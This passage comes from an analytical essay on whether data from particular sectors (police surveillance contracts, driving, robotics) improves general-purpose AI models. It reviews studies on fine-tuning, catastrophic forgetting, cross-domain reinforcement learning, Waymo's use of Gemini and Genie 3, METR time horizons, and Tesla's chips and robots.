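*y*ᵢₜ is the number of commercial products that company *i* had released by half-year *t*, and *k* is the number of half-years since its first contract. *D*ᵢ is 1 if that contract was data-rich and 0 if it was data-scarce. γᵢ removes lasting differences between companies, αₜ removes changes that affect all companies at once, and εᵢₜ is the remaining error. β₂ₖ then measures the rise in products after a data-scarce contract, and β₁ₖ measures the extra rise after a data-rich one.

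After three years, β₂ₖ was about 5.8 products and β₁ₖ was about 1.9 (standard error 0.55). The extra 1.9 products equal 20.2% of what companies had typically released before their contracts. Data-rich contracts also led to 2.9 extra government products, so the additional police work did not crowd out the commercial work.

Beraja and colleagues tested several other explanations:

- **Better companies.** Companies with data-rich contracts were older, better funded and more productive to begin with. But the two groups' output was not diverging before the contracts, and controlling for age, funding and earlier software hardly changed the estimate.
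- **Better contracts.** Controlling for the contract's value, the wealth of the area and the tasks in the contract made little difference either.
- **Reputation.** Winning a data-rich contract might impress investors and customers. The effect remained among subsidiaries whose parent group already had a government contract, and for which another win was less of a signal.
- **Political connections.** The result held without contracts from Beijing and Shanghai, and also without contracts from a company's home province.
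- **Practice with large datasets.** Companies with data-rich contracts released more software for storing and moving data, so they probably did learn from the experience. Allowing for this barely changed the main result, which suggests that the data and trained algorithms mattered directly.

The finding is fairly convincing, although the figure of about two products is less exact than it looks. The estimated gain was 1.0 product after one year, 0.5 after eighteen months and 1.9 after three years. The algorithm that sorted the software into commercial and government products matched human labels only 72% of the time. The study also compares companies with one another, so part of a company's gain may have come at the expense of competitors. Beraja and colleagues acknowledge that giving data to particular companies could discourage others from entering the market.

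The main limitation of this evidence for general AI is that the police systems and the commercial products used the same technology. A company with more video of faces can build a better face recogniser and sell it to shops as well as police forces, much as a robotaxi company could sell its pedestrian detector to a maker of delivery robots. Nobody measured whether the companies' models became better at reading or reasoning. There was little reason to expect it, because the contracts date from before large language models were in wide commercial use, when companies typically built a separate model for each task.

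### Driving data in a general-purpose model

Developers can now take a model that already does many tasks and train it further on one sector's data, such as driving data. The same weights serve all of the model's tasks, and basic fine-tuning adjusts them to reduce driving errors without protecting abilities that the driving data doesn't exercise. The model can lose those abilities, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

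This is a practical problem for the driving industry. Waymo and other developers of driving systems use general-purpose models partly because these models know about things that cars rarely encounter. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation*, by Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), tests how much of that knowledge survives fine-tuning. They built Fidelity Driving Bench, a collection of 180,000 driving scenes from 15 sources with 900,000 questions and answers, and set aside 1,000 images of unusual scenes for testing.

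To find the unusual scenes, they gave each element *e* of a scene, such as a goose or a police officer, a rarity score:

*r*(*e*) = log[(*N* + α)/(*n*ₑ + α)]

*N* is the total number of images, *n*ₑ is the number that contain the element, and α is a small constant that prevents extreme scores. Without α, an element that appears in 10 of 200,000 images scores about 9.9, and one that appears in half of them scores 0.7. A program added up the scores in each image and adjusted the total so that a street full of ordinary cars wouldn't count as rare. People then checked the 2,500 or so highest-scoring images and kept 1,000.

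The test asks a model to point out the noteworthy objects in an image, without any hints. Another language model judges the answer, giving 1 for each object that the model clearly noticed, 0.5 for a vague mention and 0 for a miss. The average is the model's recall, *R*. Mao and colleagues define the Knowledge Retention Rate as:

*R*(fine-tuned model) / *R*(original model)

A rate of 100% means that the model detects as many rare objects as it did before training on driving data, and a higher rate would mean that the driving data had improved it. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small general-purpose model that takes in images and text. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a lighter kind of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small number of extra ones. The Drive Expert Adapter is the researchers' own method.

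| Version of the model | Recall of rare objects | Knowledge retained | Traffic questions | Scene description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.8 | – | 28.7 | 56.6 |
| Full fine-tuning | 23.6 | 64.3% | 35.4 | 54.7 |
| LoRA | 23.8 | 64.6% | 22.3 | 53.1 |
| Drive Expert Adapter | 29.0 | 79.0% | 41.0 | 58.8 |

Full fine-tuning made the model better at questions about traffic but worse at noticing rare objects, even though every test image shows a road. LoRA, which Mao and colleagues describe as the gentler method, retained almost exactly as much as full fine-tuning in this comparison and did worse on traffic questions. Across six models, LoRA retained between 43% and 71%.

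These figures may overstate how much knowledge the models lost, because the judge credits a model only for what it mentions. A model that has learned from driving data to list cars and traffic lights might omit a goose that it could still identify if asked. That omission would be dangerous when driving, but it would be a smaller loss than being unable to identify the goose at all.

The Drive Expert Adapter did best because it does not change any of the original weights. It adds trained text-like prompts and small expert modules, and a routing program picks the modules that suit the scene. Removing these additions restores the original model, which has learned nothing from driving. The method therefore protects general ability by keeping the driving knowledge separate, which also prevents that knowledge from improving the general model.

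### Robot training

Training a model to control a robot can damage its other abilities far more. In *TwinBrainVLA*, Yu, Lian and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the general-purpose model Qwen3-VL only on robot data. Its score on POPE, a test of whether a model can tell if particular objects are in a picture, fell from 88.87% to 0.04%.

POPE's questions have yes-or-no answers, so random guessing would score about 50%. A score near zero suggests that the model had stopped giving usable answers, perhaps because it had learned to produce movements instead of words. The test can't measure how much visual knowledge the model retained, but the model could no longer do an ordinary task that it used to do well.

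Mixing general material into the training is a common remedy for the loss of general ability. Yu and colleagues tried equal amounts of robot data and general questions about images, but general performance still fell steeply. Their solution uses two copies of the model. One stays frozen, so it learns nothing from the robot data, while the other learns to control the robot by drawing on the frozen copy's general knowledge. The robot benefited from that knowledge. With the model Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the average success rate on four simulated robot tasks rose from 52.5% to 58.4%. Extra size probably doesn't explain the gain, since a single model with 7 billion weights reached 44.8%.

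A general model can be trained on robot data without severe forgetting. Hancock, Wu and colleagues (2025) note in *Actions as Language* that robot data usually looks nothing like the text and pictures a general model was trained on. They rewrote the robot's movements as ordinary language, such as an instruction to move forward by 4.2 centimetres, and then fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 with LoRA. The model kept more than 85% of its general visual performance. OpenVLA, an earlier robot model, scored zero on 10 of the 12 general tests, although the model it was built from could do all of them.

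Hancock and colleagues also tried LoRA with arbitrary symbols in place of words for the movements. That version kept about as much general ability, so the light fine-tuning probably explains most of the benefit. LoRA gave no such protection in the driving experiment, which used different models and a different test, so it does not reliably prevent the loss. Even in the more favourable robot experiment, the robot data did little harm but did not make Gemma better overall. Its scores rose on three tests and fell on nine.

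### Xiaomi's evidence for positive transfer

The Chinese electronics and car company Xiaomi reports a much better result. In *MiMo-Embodied*, Hao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained one model for both driving and robotics and concluded that the two fields strongly reinforce each other. They started from MiMo-VL, Xiaomi's general model for images and text, and compared several ways of training it. The table shows average scores on robotics tests, on the subset of those tests covering spatial understanding, and on driving tests.

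| Training | Robotics | Spatial understanding | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (MiMo-VL) | 47.7 | 55.3 | 32.7 |
| Robotics only | 57.4 | 61.0 | 32.3 |
| Driving only | 44.5 | 56.3 | 57.4 |
| Both, mixed together | 59.2 | 62.0 | 55.2 |
| Both, in four stages | 63.7 | 66.0 | 63.4 |

Training the model on data from only one field did not improve its performance in the other. Robotics data left driving performance almost unchanged, and driving data lowered the robotics score by 3.2 points. Most of that drop came from tests of where and how to handle objects, such as finding the part of a tool to hold. The score on those tests fell from 38.7 to 26.3. Spatial understanding rose by one point, which makes sense because both driving and robotics require judging distances and positions.

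The mixed version is the fairest test of transfer because Hao and colleagues kept the total amount of training about the same. Adding driving data raised the robotics score from 57.4 to 59.2, while the driving score fell from 57.4 to 55.2. Driving data therefore seems to have helped robotics a little as part of a mixture, but driving didn't benefit in return.

The four-stage version did much better in both fields, but its training differed in other ways too. After learning robotics and then driving, the model was trained to write out its reasoning step by step. It then went through reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards good answers and training makes such answers more likely. These extra stages could have improved both scores without any transfer between robots and cars.

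An appendix gives results on eight general visual tests, which is where a gain beyond physical tasks would show up. Six scores rose and two fell:

| Test | MiMo-VL | After all four stages |
|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro, standard version | 42.4 | 52.1 |
| MMMU-Pro, questions inside images | 36.0 | 45.8 |
| AI2D (diagrams) | 81.8 | 84.2 |
| V* (visual search) | 81.7 | 82.7 |
| PixmoCount (counting) | 73.4 | 77.5 |
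| CountBench (counting) | 85.3 | 87.4 |
| Mantis (several images at once) | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| VLMs are Blind (simple shapes) | 74.9 | 72.3 |

The average rose by 3.3 points, and the two versions of MMMU-Pro account for three quarters of the increase. MMMU-Pro asks questions from many academic subjects, so the improvement extends beyond physical tasks. The cause is unclear. Hao and colleagues suggest that the specialised training helped the model recognise fine detail and grasp structure. But the training also included MiMo-VL's general data, with problems in mathematics and science, as well as the reasoning practice and reinforcement learning. Any of these seems more likely than pictures of traffic to have improved the model's answers to academic questions.

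The gain in counting is also easy to explain, because the training data included PixMo-Points, which trains models to count objects by pointing at each one, and one of the counting tests comes from the same project.

Xiaomi's published comparison of training methods covers only robotics and driving, and it includes no model trained on general data in place of the driving data. The appendix is good evidence that a model can learn to drive without losing its general visual skills, but it can't show that learning to drive improved them.

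### Reinforcement learning from one subject to another

The experiments on driving and robots mostly trained models to imitate examples. Gains from reinforcement learning seem more likely to carry over to other sectors, because the model has to work out for itself how to reach a correct answer. It typically writes several attempts at each problem, and a program rewards the ones that pass its checks.

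Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, each on 5,000 problems from one domain (mathematics, science, logic or puzzles). The model wrote eight answers to each problem. The table shows how many percentage points each copy gained on each test.

| Trained on | Maths test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
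| Maths | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Every number in the table is positive. Training on logic problems about who is lying improved maths almost as much as training on maths did. Maths training helped logic far less, adding 9 points compared with 77 from logic training.

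Some of this apparent transfer is probably not better reasoning. The science test, GPQA, offers four possible answers to each question, so guessing should score about 25%. The model scored around 10% before maths training, which means it often failed to give a usable answer, and 19.6% afterwards, still below guessing. Much of the improvement may have come from learning to finish an answer and present it in the expected form.

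Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, found a similar pattern with larger models and more varied tasks. They trained models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights on 3,000 problems from each of six domains. Scores in maths, code and science rose after training in other domains. Scores in logic, table reading and predicting a program's output improved meaningfully only after training on those same tasks.

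Cheng and colleagues think the difference comes from pre-training. A model has already seen a lot of maths, code and science, and practice on almost any reasoning task helps it use that knowledge. It has seen much less of the other material, so it has to learn new skills there. Yang and colleagues independently offer the same explanation for their results.

If this is right, it weakens the case that any particular industry matters. A laboratory can improve a model's maths with computer-generated logic puzzles that cost almost nothing, so industry data with the same effect adds little. An industry's data is most distinctive where it teaches skills that pre-training missed, but those skills seem to carry over least.

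### Conditions that favour transfer

Transfer is more likely when developers train on a broad mixture of data. In the driving experiments, models trained on 13 datasets retained 71% and 74% of their ability to notice rare objects, while four models trained on a single narrow dataset retained between 32% and 54%. The models also differed in other ways, but in a closer comparison, the Drive Expert Adapter retained 76% with a dataset from eight sources and 79% with a larger one from fifteen.

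The order of training also matters. When Yang and colleagues trained a model on science and then on maths, its science score fell from 38.3% to 25.4%, about the level of guessing. When they trained it on maths first, its science score reached 40.8%. Training on maths, science and logic together raised the logic score from 88.1% to 95.4% and the science score slightly, but lowered the maths score by about two points. A company that fine-tunes a finished model on driving alone therefore risks weakening its general ability. A laboratory that mixes some driving video into broad training is less likely to cause forgetting, although the failed robot mixture shows that mixing doesn't always prevent it.

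Shared skills help too, but two tasks can share a general approach without sharing the detailed steps. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) tested models on maths after reinforcement learning on artificial tasks. The model trained on a mixture of tasks did better on five harder maths tests, while one trained on less varied tasks did better on an easier test. The researchers conclude that a model can transfer a preference for working out a problem's structure to a new subject, but needs practice in that subject to carry out the steps reliably.

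Training on business data can help general reasoning less than one might expect. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) covers training in maths, code, general reasoning and SQL, the language companies use to query databases. It calculates the minimum accuracy a model should reach outside its training domain. Training raised this minimum in nine of the twelve pairings of training and test domains. Maths training raised it in all three other domains, but SQL training lowered it for maths.

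Answers that a program can check are valuable because they make reinforcement learning possible. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trained a model to find counterexamples to mathematical statements, then tested it on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The original model got 83% right and already formatted its answers correctly, so better formatting could not explain a gain. Training it to imitate examples left the score at 82%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 88%. This gain is much smaller than the 20-point gains in the other experiments, and the training and test tasks are both mathematical.

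Answers are easier to check in some domains than in others. Cheng and colleagues could check a program by running it against a set of tests, but they needed another model to judge answers to open-ended science questions. They also found that choosing problems of suitable difficulty improved results within a domain but reduced transfer to others. A company that tunes its training closely to its own product may therefore lose some of the benefit in other domains.

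A program can check some driving results, such as whether a simulated car hits something or leaves the road. After Xiaomi's model had learned to imitate human drivers, reinforcement learning raised its score on one planning test from 87.4 to 91.0. Hao and colleagues didn't test whether that step improved anything besides driving. Commercial coding data looks more promising for general AI, since a computer can check the work and models already have a great deal of related knowledge from pre-training.

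## Transport: what driving has taken from general AI and what it has given back

Driving data seems to do little for a general-purpose model, but driving engineers could still invent methods that general laboratories adopt. Waymo has had a long time to do so, having started as Google's self-driving project in 2009, well before neural networks came to dominate AI research. According to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), its early cars ran many specialised models, such as one for detecting pedestrians and another for detecting when a light turned green. Srikanth Thirumalai, who is in charge of Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that the company gradually moved to fewer, larger models, "riding the AI wave".

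Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains the appeal of larger driving models. They follow the same scaling laws as language models, so their performance improves predictably as developers add data and computing power. Waymo adopted this approach after language-model laboratories had shown how much scaling could improve performance.

### How EMMA turned Gemini into a driver

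Waymo's researchers soon tried using a general model as the whole driving system. Hwang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *EMMA*, recast driving as a series of questions that Gemini answers in writing. They describe Gemini as a function:

*O* = *G*(*T*, *V*)

*T* is text, *V* is images or video, and *O* is the text that Gemini writes in reply. Most of the work lay in translating driving into this form:

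1. Cameras around the car supply the video.
2. A navigation system supplies a command such as "turn left". The car's recent positions go in as text, as pairs of coordinates on a map seen from above.
3. The model describes the scene, gives the coordinates of the objects that matter, says what each of them is doing and chooses one of 12 general decisions, such as keeping to a low speed.
4. The model writes the coordinates the car should pass through next, and other software converts them into steering and acceleration.

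Hwang and colleagues then fine-tuned Gemini on Waymo's driving logs. The logs already recorded where the car went, so nobody had to label the correct path. For the written reasoning, existing driving models picked out the important objects and Gemini wrote the descriptions, so the general model also produced some of the training material.

The model writes positions as ordinary numbers in text, which reuses as much as possible of what Gemini learned in pre-training. Special symbols, like those used by an earlier traffic-forecasting system called MotionLM, would have made the output shorter. Other driving tasks fit the same text format. For example, the model reports a nearby vehicle as seven numbers for its position, size and direction, followed by a word for its type.

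EMMA achieved the best results of its time on one public test of planning, which uses the nuScenes dataset. Training it on planning, object detection and road layout together improved all three, which is positive transfer, but only among driving tasks. Hwang and colleagues call EMMA a generalist because it does many jobs within driving.

Much of EMMA's method came from general AI. Language-model researchers had introduced step-by-step written reasoning in 2022, and an earlier vision model had already written object locations as text. EMMA also produced some findings of its own. The model planned about equally well whether it wrote its reasoning before or after the path, so it could write the path first and skip the reasoning when time was short. Listing objects in order of distance also improved detection, although ordering had not helped the earlier vision model. General AI laboratories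 might find uses for these findings, but they look more like adaptations to driving than methods that general AI needed.

### Gemini's smaller role in Waymo's taxis

EMMA was a research model, and Hwang and colleagues listed serious obstacles to putting it on the road. It couldn't combine camera images with data from radar or from lidar, which measures distance with lasers. It also needed more computing power than conventional systems, and realistic testing would require expensive simulation.

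Gemini's knowledge plays a smaller part in the system that Waymo described a year later. In 2024, Waymo's head of research, Drago Anguelov, had spoken of combining ideas from driving with advances in generative AI, according to Waymo (2024). Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the result, the Waymo Foundation Model, which has a fast part and a slow part. The fast part combines camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions. The slow part is a vision-language model, which takes in images and text, that Waymo trained using Gemini and fine-tuned on driving data. Both parts feed a third component that predicts what other road users will do and proposes a path.

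The slow part helps in situations that cars rarely encounter. If a vehicle is on fire ahead, the lane beside it may be physically clear, but the vision-language model can signal that the car should turn around. General knowledge also helps with everyday questions. In Vanhoucke's slides in *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, a model is asked whether a car may park in a particular spot at 4 p.m. on a Wednesday and answers that the car can stay for an hour.

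By August 2026, Waymo had concluded that vision-language models reason well about a scene but are too slow for real-time control and too weak at judging space. Waymo therefore uses their output as hints for a system it built for driving. A separate safety layer checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. Thirumalai told Axios that systems that use a single network from camera to steering wheel had not met Waymo's safety standard. He was also defending Waymo's approach against competitors such as Tesla, which uses a single network.

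Waymo's large models are too big to run in a car, so engineers train smaller ones to reproduce their behaviour. This technique, called distillation, is also common among developers of language models. According to Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026), the company also distilled its newer driving software into a version for cars with an older computer.

Passengers can now talk to Gemini in some Waymo cars, but this is not evidence about how the cars drive. The assistant can change the music or the temperature, and passengers can ask it to have the car pull over. It cannot steer or choose the route, and it receives no real-time driving data (Gangwar, 2026, *Waymo's self-driving cars get Gemini integration*).

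### A simulator built on Genie 3

Toews predicted in 2019 that driving companies would develop simulation software that would benefit other industries. In the best-documented recent case, a driving company instead built its simulator on a general-purpose model. The Waymo World Model, which Waymo announced in February 2026, is built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D scenes.

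Genie 3 learned how the world looks and moves from a very large and varied collection of videos. Waymo's engineers then trained it further to produce lidar readings along with camera images. Ordinary videos contain no lidar data, so the model had to learn what Waymo's sensors would register in the kinds of scenes it could already generate.

The engineers can control a simulation in three ways. They can supply driving actions to find out what would have happened if, for example, a car had gone ahead instead of giving way. They can rearrange the road, the traffic lights and the other road users. They can also type a description of the conditions, such as snow or dusk. The model can turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what a Waymo car would have sensed there.

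According to Waymo, most of the industry's simulators learn from scratch, using only recordings from their developers' own cars. Genie is a general model with broader training, so Waymo can use it to simulate events its cars have little chance of recording, such as a tornado or an encounter with an elephant.

*NVIDIA OmniDreams*, published in June 2026, describes a similar approach, in which the company further trained an existing model to make a driving simulator. The simulator responds to each action the driving software takes. Older simulators that reconstruct recorded scenes do this poorly once the car leaves the recorded route.

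Waymo thanked 22 researchers at Google DeepMind for discussions and insights. With that much contact, ideas could also reach the people who build Genie. Waymo needs stable, physically accurate scenes, so it may notice faults that players of a virtual world would ignore. But the documented help went to Waymo, and nothing in Waymo's account indicates that Genie 3 got better at anything else as a result.

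### Whether better general models drive better

If driving depended mainly on general intelligence, each new general model should drive better than the last. *LightEMMA* (Qiao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this without fine-tuning the models. Its updated results cover 15 models, with three versions from each of five families.

Each model received one image from a car's front camera and the car's speed and curvature (how sharply it was turning) over the previous three seconds. It described the scene, decided what the car should do and then wrote six pairs of speed *v* and curvature κ for the next three seconds. A program converted these into positions, half a second at a time:

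*x*ₜ₊₁ = *x*ₜ + *v*ₜ cos(θₜ) Δ*t*

*y*ₜ₊₁ = *y*ₜ + *v*ₜ sin(θₜ) Δ*t*

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + κₜ*v*ₜ Δ*t*

Here *x* and *y* are the car's position, θ is its direction and Δ*t* is 0.5 seconds. The researchers compared the car's predicted path with its actual path across 3,908 images from nuScenes. The table shows the average error in metres.

| Family | Earliest version tested | Middle version | Latest version tested |
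|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 1.07 (4o) | 1.07 (5.0) | 1.17 (5.2) |
| Claude Sonnet | 1.08 (3.7) | 1.25 (4.0) | 1.44 (4.6) |
| Gemini Flash | 1.25 (2.0) | 1.54 (2.5) | 1.10 (3.0) |
| Qwen | 1.69 (2.0) | 1.45 (2.5) | 1.21 (3.0) |
| Llama | 1.53 (3.2, small) | 1.32 (3.2, large) | 1.25 (4.0) |

The error fell in five of the ten steps from one version to the next, rose in four and stayed the same in one. Claude got worse twice in a row, although each version was a stronger general model than the one before.

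The test may hide some progress. Four models from three families scored between 1.07 and 1.10, and none did better, which suggests that the test itself limits scores to about that level. The models had no navigation instructions, so they sometimes had no way to predict that the driver was about to turn left. A safe path could also count as an error if it differed from the one the driver chose.

Some mistakes, however, were real failures of judgement. Just after a right turn, models often predicted that the car would keep turning, even when the image showed a straight road ahead. The models were also very slow. The fastest took 4.5 seconds per image, long enough for a car at 30 miles an hour to travel about 60 metres. Newer versions were usually slower than older ones.

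The results from EMMA and *LightEMMA* are compatible. A general model is a good starting point for a driving system, but it needs training on driving, and gains in maths or coding don't reliably improve its driving. This is indirect evidence about whether driving improves general skill. If the skills overlap so little that general progress barely improves driving, then better driving probably adds little to general skill. Transfer can be stronger in one direction, though, as when training on logic improved a model's maths much more than training on maths improved its logic.

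### METR's comparison of rates of progress

Driving has also improved at a different pace. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* extended the organisation's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, from software to mathematics, science questions, computer use and driving. METR estimates the horizon by fitting a curve:

*p* = *c* + (1 − *c*) / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

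*p* is the chance that the system succeeds at a task that takes a person time *t*. *h* is the time horizon, and *c* is the chance of guessing the right answer, which is zero unless the task is something like a multiple-choice question. β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For example, a system with a one-hour horizon succeeds at about 65% of half-hour tasks and 35% of two-hour tasks if guessing doesn't help and β is 0.6, the typical value in METR's software tests.

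For benchmarks with results broken down by difficulty, METR estimated both *h* and β from those results. For benchmarks with only an overall score, METR assumed β was 0.6 and calculated the *h* that would produce that score.

METR needed another method for driving because a journey has no fixed list of tasks. It used data on Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which a human driver must supervise, and counted each disengagement, or driver takeover, as a failure. If failures arrive at a constant rate and the average time between them is *m*, the chance of driving for time *t* without one is e^(−*t*/*m*). That chance is one half when *t* = *m* ln 2, or about 0.69*m*. A car that averaged 60 miles between disengagements at 30 miles an hour would have a 50% horizon of about 83 minutes.

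| Area | Time horizon | How fast it was growing |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics and science questions | About 50 to 200 minutes | Doubled every 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer through its screen | 40 to 100 times shorter | At similar rates |
| Driving with Tesla's software | – | About 0.6 doublings a year, or one every 20 months |

At these rates, the driving horizon grows about 1.5-fold in a year, while the horizons for software and reasoning grow between 4-fold and 64-fold.

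The driving figure is rough. It comes from a website that gathers reports from surveys and two tracking apps, and drivers may switch the system on only where they expect it to work well. METR converted distances into times by assuming speeds of 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways. METR thinks Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla, but Waymo doesn't publish the figures needed to include it. Waymo has claimed thousands of miles between interventions since 2017, but METR wasn't sure how to interpret this.

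The two kinds of progress may also differ in difficulty. If failure is equally likely at any point in a drive, doubling the horizon for driving means halving the failures per hour, and the remaining failures tend to be unusual events that are hard to collect and practise. A robotaxi company also needs its cars to fail on far fewer than half of journeys, so a horizon based on 50% success is a poor measure of whether a car is ready to carry passengers.

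Even so, the gap is too large to come from the assumed speeds, because changing them by the same factor in every year would shift the horizon but not its growth rate. Software and reasoning could advance quickly while the best-documented driving system advanced slowly, so general AI did not need rapid progress in driving. The gap also suggests that general advances weren't enough to make Tesla's cars improve at the same pace, which fits Waymo's view that better AI alone is no shortcut.

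The gap can't measure how much driving contributed to general AI, because a slowly improving industry might still invent a method that language-model laboratories adopt. METR mentions an observation that chess programs plausibly have time horizons of years. Those programs can't do anything else, so a long horizon in one domain may mean little for general capability.

### What driving has given back

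The oldest candidate is imitation learning, in which a system learns by copying skilled behaviour. In the late 1980s Dean Pomerleau, at Carnegie Mellon University, trained a small neural network called ALVINN to steer a van by imitating a human driver. A well-known weakness of this approach is that a small steering error takes the vehicle into a position the human driver never demonstrated, where it is likely to make a larger error.

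Researchers at Carnegie Mellon later proposed a remedy called DAgger and tried it on a kart-racing video game. The learner acts, an expert shows what it should have done in the situations it reached, and those corrections become new training examples. Some developers of language models now use a related form of distillation, in which a small model generates answers and a larger one corrects them. This is probably the best example of an idea from driving research helping general models.

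This work is weak evidence that robotaxis have contributed to general AI, though. It was done at a university long before the robotaxi industry existed, and a racing game was just one convenient test. Learning from an expert's corrections is useful for any system whose mistakes affect the situations it faces next, so researchers working on robots or other games might well have developed the method without studying driving.

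Open driving datasets have spread more visibly. nuScenes contains 1,000 urban scenes recorded with cameras, radar and lidar. *LightEMMA* used it to test GPT, Claude and Gemini, not to train them. Tests can still influence research if developers try to improve their scores, but the *LightEMMA* results don't suggest that they were trying very hard. Xiaomi did train a general vision model on driving data, but the clear gains were mostly within driving.

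### Tesla's cars and its humanoid robot

Tesla offers a more direct route from cars to more general AI, because it is also developing a humanoid robot, Optimus. A car only has to steer, accelerate and brake, while a robot that could work in a factory one day and a kitchen the next would have a good deal of general capability, at least in physical tasks. Driving technology reused in such a robot would therefore matter more than a pedestrian detector reused in a delivery robot.

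Tesla's cars and humanoid robots share computing power. Tesla reported in its second-quarter update for 2026 that its newer training cluster in Texas, Cortex 2, supports software for both. Cortex 2 has more than 115 megawatts of capacity, and the older Cortex 1 has more than 90. A company that builds a cluster for cars can therefore start on robots sooner. But Tesla plans to use the first Optimus robots to collect training data, which suggests that its huge stock of driving recordings isn't enough to train a robot. Xiaomi's results also suggest this, since driving data made its model worse at judging how to handle objects.

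Tesla's chips have followed a similar path. In August 2026, *Tesla doubles down on custom AI chips* (Lee, 2026) reported Elon Musk's claim that the company's coming AI5 chip would deliver two to three times the performance per watt of NVIDIA's products in cars and Optimus, at perhaps a tenth of the cost. On November 22, Musk wrote that AI5 would go to Optimus while cars stayed on the existing AI4, according to Teslarati's *Tesla eyes AI5 chip as exclusive Optimus trait, not needed for self-driving* (2026). In April he had also named Tesla's training clusters as a priority for the chip.

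So a chip programme that grew out of cars now mainly serves a robot. Its effect on general-purpose models is still small. AI5 was only in pilot production in November, with larger volumes planned for 2027, and Tesla designs it for its own products. Robots also don't depend on car companies for their software. Several of the robot systems described earlier started from general-purpose models such as Qwen and Gemma, so robot developers can get much of what driving could offer from those models instead.

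In January 2026 Tesla also announced a $2 billion investment in xAI, the general AI laboratory behind the chatbot Grok, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Q4 Earnings* (2026). That is about 1% of NVIDIA's data-centre sales in its fiscal year 2026. At the earlier rate of 3 days for each extra 1%, the investment would bring general AI forward by about 3 days, or less if it is a single payment or xAI could have raised the money elsewhere. Tesla earns most of its revenue from selling ordinary cars, so a ban on robotaxis might not have prevented the investment.

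The agreement that came with it was about bringing "digital AI into the physical world at scale", which mostly means taking general AI into cars and robots. Tesla may also be moving in the other direction, from cars and robots toward general AI. Its summary for the first quarter of 2026, as reposted by MyToken, described work on automating digital tasks to complement the AI in its vehicles and robots. If that work led to a capable general-purpose product, it would be a better example of a driving company advancing general AI than anything Optimus has done so far.

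### Engineers who change employers

Workers who change jobs can carry knowledge that companies never publish. Wang, Feng and Sun (2025), in *AI Spillover is Different*, used more than 460 million job records from 2010 to 2023 to trace how AI workers moved among over 16,000 US companies. They took a standard equation that relates a company's output to its capital and labour, and added the AI investments of the companies it hired AI workers from.

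Companies became more productive when they hired from businesses that had invested heavily in AI. After allowing for the number of workers, the benefit was two to three times the equivalent benefit for traditional information technology. Companies that hire from AI-intensive businesses might simply be better run, but the result held when Wang and colleagues used factors that a company doesn't choose, such as how strictly different states enforce agreements not to join a competitor.

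Hiring brought large gains when the workers came from companies with few layers of management and a habit of rapid experiments, but small gains otherwise. The researchers think engineers at such companies learn a wider range of skills and get more practice making AI work under real conditions.

It is hard to say where robotaxi companies would fall. They have to prove that a change is safe before passengers depend on it, so they can't try a new version on customers every week as an internet company can. But Waymo tests its software over tens of billions of simulated miles, which lets its engineers experiment quickly without using a real car.

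The study measures company productivity, not progress in AI research, and a laboratory could become more productive by serving customers more cheaply without discovering anything. Its data end in 2023, so they mostly predate the boom in language models. It also doesn't separate moves between driving companies and general AI laboratories from other moves.

Counting the people who move from driving to general AI would not be enough, because it can leave out what general AI lost while they worked on driving. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, led AI at Tesla from 2017 to 2022 and rejoined OpenAI in 2023. OpenAI gained his five years' experience of training networks on huge amounts of video, but it had also been without him for those five years.

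### Robotaxis in late 2026

The self-driving industry is now large enough that it ought to be able to contribute substantially to general AI. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports from the state regulator's data that Waymo completed 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week, up 50% from a year earlier. The cars drove 33.3 million miles in the state from July to September, nearly half of them without a passenger.

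Waymo opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September, bringing it to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). By the end of October it had reached 15 (Infobae, 2026, *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo*). In July, Asianet Newsable's *Tesla’s Grok Playbook Meets Its Match?* put Waymo's fleet at around 3,000 vehicles and its target at a million paid rides a week by the end of the year. Tesla's second-quarter update listed seven metropolitan areas, including the San Francisco Bay Area, where a safety driver stays in the car.

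Waymo still costs Alphabet money rather than helping to fund Gemini. The group of businesses that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion from July to September on revenue of $372 million, or 0.29% of Alphabet's total, according to Infobae.

Driving has taken more methods and models from general AI than it has given back. Waymo's recent systems use Gemini for knowledge of unusual scenes and Genie 3 for simulation, and both would exist without robotaxis. In return, driving has contributed an old idea about imitation, some public test data and help for one company's robot. It may have contributed more, since laboratories say little about what goes into their models. But Alphabet owns both Waymo and Google DeepMind, and would have good reason to advertise it if millions of driverless miles had made Gemini more capable. Its published accounts describe only Gemini and Genie improving Waymo's cars. On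 this evidence, robotaxis depend heavily on continued progress in general AI, which would lose little if they disappeared.

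## Why software is different

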